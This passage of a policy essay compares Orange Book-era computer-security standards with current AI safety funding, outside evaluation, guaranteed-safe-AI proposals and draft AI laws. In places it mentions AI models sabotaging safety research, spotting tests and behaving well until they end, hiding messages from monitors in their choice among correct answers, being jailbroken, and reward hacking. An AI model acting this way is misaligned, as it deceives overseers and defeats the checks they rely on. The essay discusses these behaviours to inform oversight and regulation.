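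The American call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), came from the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that had paid for the 1976 undecidability proof. It required "rigorous evidence" for any claim that a system was safe, from analysis backed by experiments, by mathematical proof or by both. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system and under what conditions it would hold. NSF would return a proposal unread if it lacked separate sections on the system's components, the reasons for the work, the safety plan and how to validate the results.

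NSF ruled out research on protecting AI systems from adversaries, so a project to stop people from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice would have struggled to qualify in 2023. Two years later, the same project would have fit under the "safeguards" heading of Britain's Challenge Fund. The two governments had defined the boundary between safety and security in nearly opposite ways, so researchers seeking funding had good reason to choose their problem, or at least their description of it, to suit the funder.

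The first awards closely matched the NSF call. Of the 11 projects that NSF described, most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for learning under uncertainty. Only two dealt mainly with AI that generates text or other sequences, one at Harvard and one shared by the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois. Even the Harvard project was meant to produce mathematically rigorous methods with "solid theoretical assurances".

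Some of the winners also adopted the sponsor's terms. The GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, presented one of its projects as an approach to the programme's goal of "end-to-end safety". But the lab already had specialists in robotics, control and learning. A funder can get projects that match its definition by choosing researchers whose work already fits, even if nobody changes subject. To show that the definition changed what researchers study, someone would have to compare the winners' earlier work with their later work, and with the work of applicants whom NSF turned down.

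Britain's funding calls moved towards the language of security, though less completely than the AI Security Institute's change of name might suggest. Before the change, the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* described AI safety as protecting society from harm and invited work on the systems and infrastructure around AI models. The programme continued after the change, and the institute announced the 20 winners in April 2025.

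The Challenge Fund tied money to the official agenda more tightly. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* required proposals to address the institute's priority areas and to offer research that would not happen without the grant. Applicants have every reason to say they meet that second condition, and whether the research would have happened anyway is also the hardest question to answer about the Orange Book. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* described the fund as a contribution to national security. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists control and alignment among the four priority areas, so the security framing did not exclude them.

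The Alignment Project's wording varied with the audience. The UK government's February 2026 announcement of the first awards, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, defined alignment as "steering advanced AI systems to reliably act as we intend them to". For researchers, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* listed two narrower challenges: preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try to take such actions.

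A strict reading of the narrower version would exclude a model that flatters its users or misunderstands what they want, unless the consequences became serious enough. But in practice the institute encouraged applicants to go beyond its listed problems and pointed them to the research lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. It organised the work by discipline, from theory to experiment. This approach was much looser than the Orange Book's fixed lists.

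The funding was less dependable than the early announcements implied. In February the government expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. In October the finance ministry promised the institute another £120 million, more than four times the project's first round. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed that sum under "AI Security", alongside £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes. The government did not say how much of the £120 million would go to alignment.

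### A programme that changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, gave an unusually clear reason for redirecting one of its programmes. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA originally planned, in early 2024, to demonstrate that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work. Part of the plan was to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In June 2025 ARIA sought a single team to lead the machine-learning side of that part, with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

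Five months later, ARIA changed the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it explained that the pace of frontier AI had "fundamentally altered our path". General-purpose models were improving so fast that ARIA preferred to extend the tools rather than pay for specialised AI to use them. It has since moved the programme towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and now plans to fund a few projects through a rolling call.

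This is one of the few cases in which a sponsor publicly explained why a large piece of AI safety research changed direction, and the reason it gave was technical progress. The government's priorities may have influenced the choice of cybersecurity, but the field also suits formal verification and the background of ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the Pentagon's HACMS programme.

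### The other sponsors

A computer scientist who wanted to build a secure operating system in 1980 had few sources of funding besides the Defense Department and its contractors. Alignment researchers can seek funding from governments, AI companies or charitable foundations. These sponsors also work together, so it is difficult to tell whose definition a grant reflects.

NSF ran its programme in partnership with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and said the programme aimed to build on the three partners' joint goals. The Alignment Project has at least fifteen supporters, including the British, Canadian and Australian governments' AI institutes, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the first round. The government's announcement does not include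 a breakdown of the rest.

OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own alignment research and wanted this grant to support independent work and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. No current law requires a company to pay outsiders for conceptual research. OpenAI's stated reason is that no single organisation can make highly capable AI safe. That reason concerns the research problem and would apply with or without a statute.

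That is good evidence that legal definitions haven't captured the field, but it doesn't rule out influence by sponsors. The companies paying for alignment research also build the systems under study, and they might prefer problems whose solutions make a product more useful or easier to defend to regulators. A company could also support a government fund partly to show good faith while legislators decide how strictly to regulate the company. Grant announcements are a poor guide to such motives, and they can't be added up to find total spending on alignment research because companies rarely separate it from their other research spending.

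### What outside evaluators test

Buyers could tell from an Orange Book rating which class a product had reached. Britain's institute deliberately avoided issuing anything similar. The government said in its 2023 plan that the institute would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. Neither body gives companies a grade to advertise, so they have no reason to design a model around one.

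The British institute's tests have nevertheless gone beyond the weapons and crimes that the government emphasised in 2025. In November that year it reported alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them before release. In April 2026 it described testing whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. By July it was attacking the internal systems that leading companies use to monitor their models, to find weaknesses. It could do some of this only because the companies gave it access, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary.

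Two agreements from late 2026 give private evaluators even closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

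The scopes come from contracts rather than a list of statutory tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which no American statute requires anyone to study. Officials did influence the arrangements somewhat. California already makes large developers explain how they use outside evaluators, and the European Code requires most signatories to use them for its named risks. Both agreements also came after the companies signed the White House Accord in September. The Accord's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors became public only on 3 December, but the companies may have known for some time that outside scrutiny was coming.

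The law encourages companies to let someone check their work, but leaves them a large say in who checks it and what they look for. Under the Orange Book, by contrast, the government wrote the criteria and its own staff did the evaluations. The companies' role could change with the Accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due on 31 January 2027. If evaluators then rewrote their scopes to match the standards, and dropped problems that the standards omit, the case that official definitions are steering research would be much stronger.

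Approval requirements have had even less time to affect research. No American law in force requires official approval to release a frontier model, although the three main federal proposals would let the government block dangerous ones. Researchers therefore can't yet have learned which kinds of evidence officials will accept, whereas computer makers learned this after several years of arguing with NSA's evaluators.

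### How soon an effect could appear

The Orange Book came out in 1983, but evaluations under it peaked in 1994 and 1995. Few products had been rated by late 1986, so someone counting them then might have concluded that the criteria hardly mattered. December 2026 is about as long after the opening of the first AI safety institutes as late 1986 was after the Orange Book's publication.

Research grants also take years to produce results. NSF allowed its larger projects up to four years, so a project submitted for the January 2024 deadline could run into 2028. Researchers who began such a project under NSF's definition are probably still working on it, even if they would now frame a new proposal around security. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and New York's has not yet taken effect. A paper published in 2026 may rest on choices researchers made before either law passed.

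Europe had its own computer security criteria, which makes it a useful comparison with the United States. The equivalent today would be to compare work under the European Code, which names loss of control and manipulation, with work under California's list of disasters. But the same few companies sell their models in both places. If they run one set of tests to satisfy both, research in California could follow a definition written in Brussels, and the difference between the two laws would not show up in the results.

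## How far the comparison with AI carries

Several people have used the history of computer security to argue about AI policy, and they disagree about its lessons. Stewart Baker, a cybersecurity expert, is among the pessimists. For decades, many experts believed that the way to make computers secure was to set standards and test systems against them. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 paper written for a Microsoft research programme, Baker calls the result "at best a partial success" and thinks the reasons for the approach's failures may also apply to AI standards. Microsoft sells AI products that such standards would cover.

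Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* credits Baker with the idea that early rules often carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. Experts from all eight fields in the programme, including aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, agreed that early choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book fits this pattern, since the US scheme kept evaluating whole operating systems until 2014, long after customers had lost interest in the book's higher security classes.

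In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi reaches a similar conclusion from civilian history. In 1965 Congress told NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, to develop computing standards for federal agencies. NIST published 27 in the first ten years, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and punched cards. It has since withdrawn nearly all the standards in that series. Its current guidance on AI and cybersecurity consists of voluntary frameworks without concrete metrics. Choi infers that software practice varies too much for any single standard of care. But federal auditors said in a dozen reports that NIST lacked the money and staff for the job, so the failure may be due as much to its budget as to the nature of software.

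In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025) argue the opposite. Their main example is zero trust, a network design that treats every request as suspect until the system has checked who sent it. They say NIST guidance and government purchasing rules encouraged its development, but they also credit cloud computing and remote work, which would have made older designs inadequate under any rules. Their case has the same weakness as the case for the Orange Book, because nobody knows what companies would have done without official pressure.

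### Where the two cases differ

| Feature | Computer security, 1970s–1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 | Effect on official influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mostly purchasing criteria and directives | Some statutes with penalties | Stronger, if the duties are specific |
| Research money | Mainly defence agencies | Companies, foundations and several governments | Weaker |
| Object of study | A kernel small enough to specify | A trained network with billions of parameters | Favours tests over proofs |
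| Timing | Evaluations lasting years | New models within months | Faster, and favours quick tests |
| Source of danger | Hostile users and their programs | Hostile users, and possibly the model itself | Makes a narrow definition riskier |

A computer maker that did not need government customers could ignore the Orange Book, but an AI developer cannot avoid California's SB 53 by giving up government business. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study of seven US compliance regimes, describes the trade-off between these two approaches. A scheme based on federal purchasing covers only companies that want federal business, and it may have to stay lenient to attract them. A statute can cover every high-risk developer and set stricter requirements, but it costs the industry more. The study is about protecting AI companies from theft and sabotage,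 so it offers little direct guidance on alignment.

Statutes should therefore have more influence than purchasing criteria, but only if they specify what companies must do. SB 53 is compulsory but lets each developer write its own framework, and such a vague duty may change research less than detailed criteria that are optional for most companies, as the Orange Book's were. Purchasing rules could also become important again. A 2026 article listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* argues that federal buyers could in effect impose the licensing requirement that a new executive order on AI disclaims.

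AI safety research has many sponsors, which weakens the government's influence, because a researcher whose project does not fit one sponsor's definition can apply to another. But AI companies fund much of the research and must also obey the statutes, so a new legal duty could change what they fund without any government grant. Companies may also influence the definition. Researchers who wanted the work helped write the definition of computer security in the 1970s, and AI companies have an even larger stake in the outcome. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that regulation will be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies.

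MITRE's first security kernel had about 1,000 instructions. By contrast, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Verification is also difficult because, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains, engineers define correct software in relation to a known machine, while an AI system may act in surroundings that its designers only partly understand. A law is therefore unlikely to push researchers towards proving things about whole models any time soon, but it could push them towards the dangers they can measure with tests and away from those they cannot.

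The pace of AI development strengthens that push. If a company releases a new model every six months, a two-year evaluation will end just as the model's fourth successor appears. Patel sees the same problem in the Common Criteria, which assess one fixed configuration at one point in time. An executive order of June 2026 set a voluntary testing period of 30 days for highly capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI*. Thirty days is enough to run automated tests, but not to study how a model changes its users' habits. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommends managing risk at every stage of development, which would suit rapid releases better than a single evaluation at the end. With short cycles, researchers could also learn within a year what kind of evidence officials accept, which took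 computer makers much longer.

The last difference is smaller than it looks. Bernard Peters told the 1967 conference to treat user programs as hostile, and a Trojan horse does its damage from inside a legitimate user's session. A security kernel could restrict a program whether or not it was malicious, and similar controls can limit which files and networks an AI agent reaches. However, a Trojan horse follows fixed instructions, while a capable model might detect a test and behave well until it is over. Access controls also do not govern how an agent uses the permissions it has. If an agent may send email, the kernel will allow a persuasive lie as well as a useful reminder.

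### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The closest parallel to the Orange Book's top class is a proposal to require mathematical guarantees for powerful AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggested letting AI find the proofs. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which could be a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed the idea into a design with three parts. For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, they might work like this:

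1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the grid responds to each action, including what the engineers are unsure about.
2. A **safety specification** states which results are acceptable, for example that no power line may carry more than its safe load.
3. A **verifier** checks that the AI's proposed actions meet the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that they will not.

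The strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Suppose the model has at most a probability *e* of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the plan will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, that minimum is about 37 percent if *e* is one in a thousand and 99.9 percent if *e* is one in a million. Engineers can therefore get a stronger guarantee by improving the model or by approving the AI for a shorter period.

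Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such guarantees because testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports investing in theory, although engineers can describe the load on a bridge much more easily than the ways people might use a general-purpose AI.

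The proposal avoids bundling the three parts by giving each its own scale. The specification scale runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. A project with an excellent verifier and a poor specification would therefore score high on one scale and low on the other.

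### Is the specification the hard part?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications become harder to write as AI systems take on more general work. Their example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure of harm might work in ordinary cases but fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

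Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software. But one analysis attributed only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, and the proof did not address the rest.

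Nora Ammann, one of the 2024 paper's authors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach suits well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but does not recommend it for chatbots. A specification for a grid can list the conditions the grid must never enter, without describing human values. The world model does not have to be exact either. It can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, as long as the limit is correct.

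Ammann also describes a way to make the specification easier to write. The advanced AI runs alongside a simple backup controller that engineers already trust. Before each action, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety over the next couple of steps. If it could not, the backup takes over. Engineers then have to define when the backup can recover, which is easier than defining safe behaviour for every plan the AI might produce.

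The proposal also addresses a modern version of the covert channel, in which an untrusted AI hides a message in its choice between several correct answers. A choice between 1,024 equally good answers could carry ten bits. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. But most useful tasks have many acceptable answers, so designers would often have to settle for limiting the channel, as the Orange Book did.

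The argument over DNA shows how much depends on the wording of a specification. Some advocates want machines that make DNA to reject dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that a machine could check only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. But Dickson also mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. A sequence could therefore pass Ammann's check and still be dangerous, much as a system could satisfy the Bell–LaPadula model and still leak secrets through a file lock.

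In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that the idea is feasible, but about general AI when they explain why it matters. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. His complaint is fair against people who present proof as the answer to AI safety in general, but weaker against Ammann, who expects many narrow uses and wants other research to continue alongside.

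Another reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks that securing the world's software would be valuable but is "not really an AI safety agenda". It arguably is one under California's definition, which includes cyberattacks among the causes of catastrophic risk. Someone who mainly worries about models with hidden goals could reasonably disagree. The definition therefore affects whether verifying ordinary software counts as progress on AI safety.

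### What AI-written proofs have changed

Ammann predicted that AI would make formal proofs take much less work, and for ordinary software it has. The harder task now is deciding what to prove. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on real software problems. Writing their own specifications did not help the agents, but being given correct ones raised their success rate from 85 percent to between 94 and 96 percent, depending on the proof tool.

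An AI model can also meet most specifications on average and still leave most projects unfinished. In *Vero* (2026), the AI model GPT-5.5 met about 87 percent of the specifications when it had to write both code and proofs. If a project had 20 specifications and the model had an independent 87 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 6 percent of the time. Real specifications depend on one another, so the 6 percent figure is only an illustration.

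*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applied AI-written proofs to 239 entry points in 123 open-source software libraries. The system produced valid proofs and found hundreds of bugs. But it used existing test programs as specifications, each of which may exercise only one sequence of operations. *Pre-QED* warns that calling a library "verified" on that basis could give a false sense of security. Buyers made a similar mistake when they applied Orange Book ratings to whole networks.

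AI can help to write specifications, but the results are mixed. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of software often leave out important behaviour and include states that the real program never reaches. *SpecAgent* (2026) produced more complete specifications by having an agent plan, check and criticise its own work. People may not need to read every specification. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the xv6 operating system, someone had to decide that the main theorem was the right one, but most of the specifications did not have to be trusted because the proof checker confirmed that they supported that theorem.

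Official bodies could have more influence under these conditions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents building verified security software, identifies a mismatch between the specification and the published standard as the largest remaining risk. It recommends that standards bodies publish their standards in a form that proof tools can read. This would prevent many translation errors, but anything officials left out of a standard would also be missing from every proof based on it.

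None of these projects proved that a large trained network is safe. They can strengthen the software around a model, such as the controls on what an agent may access, but they do not resolve the objection about specifying harmless behaviour or Dickson's doubts about modelling biology or human minds.

### Choices for people drafting AI laws

Computer security offers the strongest support for separating the dangers a company must address from the strength of evidence it must provide. If a model is good at hacking but weak in biology, a regulator could demand strong evidence about cyberattacks and a simpler check for biological weapons. The argument against this is that vendors used their freedom under the Common Criteria to choose easy tests. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a security practitioner's blog post, also describes the Orange Book's fixed combinations as well thought out, despite their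 drawbacks. A sensible compromise is a compulsory list of dangers, with a separate level of evidence for each, that companies can add to. The European Code already has such a list and allows additions.

Incident reporting would help officials notice dangers that their definition had missed. Mitch and colleagues include it in all three of their model compliance schemes. But an article in Lawfare points out that state AI laws require reports without saying what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. Reports can also mislead, because a company that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than a careless one. If officials punish companies for high numbers, they will discourage monitoring. Companies may also challenge US disclosure rules under the First Amendment. These are good reasons to protect companies that report promptly, and to specify which records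 they must preserve.

Scheduled revision would stop a law from preserving the assumptions of the year it passed. By the ten-year mark, NIST estimated that a new computing standard took three years to develop internally, or five with an industry group. At that speed, an AI standard would be several generations out of date when it appeared. However, frequent revision would give companies less time to comply and lobbyists more chances to weaken the rules, and an underfunded agency might miss its deadlines. Legislators could reduce these problems by putting the basic duties in the statute and the tests in guidance that officials must review every year or two. The old tests should stay in force until new ones replace them, so that a missed deadline doesn't leave the law without tests.

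Under copyright law, security researchers waited 17 years for a temporary exemption that covered their work. AI laws could avoid a similar delay by including an exemption for outsiders who test models in good faith and report what they find. But a careless tester might publish instructions for a weapon, and a criminal might claim to be a researcher. A general exemption for "research" would be worse, because AI companies could apply it to their own most advanced models before release, when some of the main risks of losing control arise. The exemption should therefore cover only testing and reporting by outsiders, with limits on publishing dangerous details, and exclude the development of new frontier models.

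### The case for a narrow definition

Some of the Orange Book's faults came from features that made it enforceable. An evaluator could check whether a product had labels or an audit log, but could not have checked whether it met a general duty to be secure. Choi cites the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider, who found that flexible cybersecurity standards leave courts with "great difficulty" in deciding whether a company took reasonable care. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether organisations follow the many existing AI security standards. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, argues that safety testing can work when it is "narrow, expert-led and fast", and warns of political interference if the law does not set clear standards and limits.

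On this view, a law that reliably prevents a few disasters is better than one that names every danger and changes nothing. The argument is strong when the government wants to block a product or fine a company, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. But even narrow requirements need enforcement. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, approved a Microsoft service after five years despite serious reservations, partly because the programme lacked the resources to continue. The companies under review also pay the outside assessors. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessment firms had recommended the Microsoft service although they could not examine it fully. One of the firms denied this.

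The need for enforceable rules is also a weaker reason to keep a definition narrow when it decides what companies report or what the government funds. A mistaken grant wastes some money, but a mistaken penalty can keep a safe product off the market. Legislators could therefore use a short list of disasters for penalties and a broader definition for reporting and research. The government might then fund research on reward hacking and collect confidential reports about it without treating it as grounds for blocking a model. The broader definition would need its own budget, since the one in the Computer Security Act came with very little money for research.
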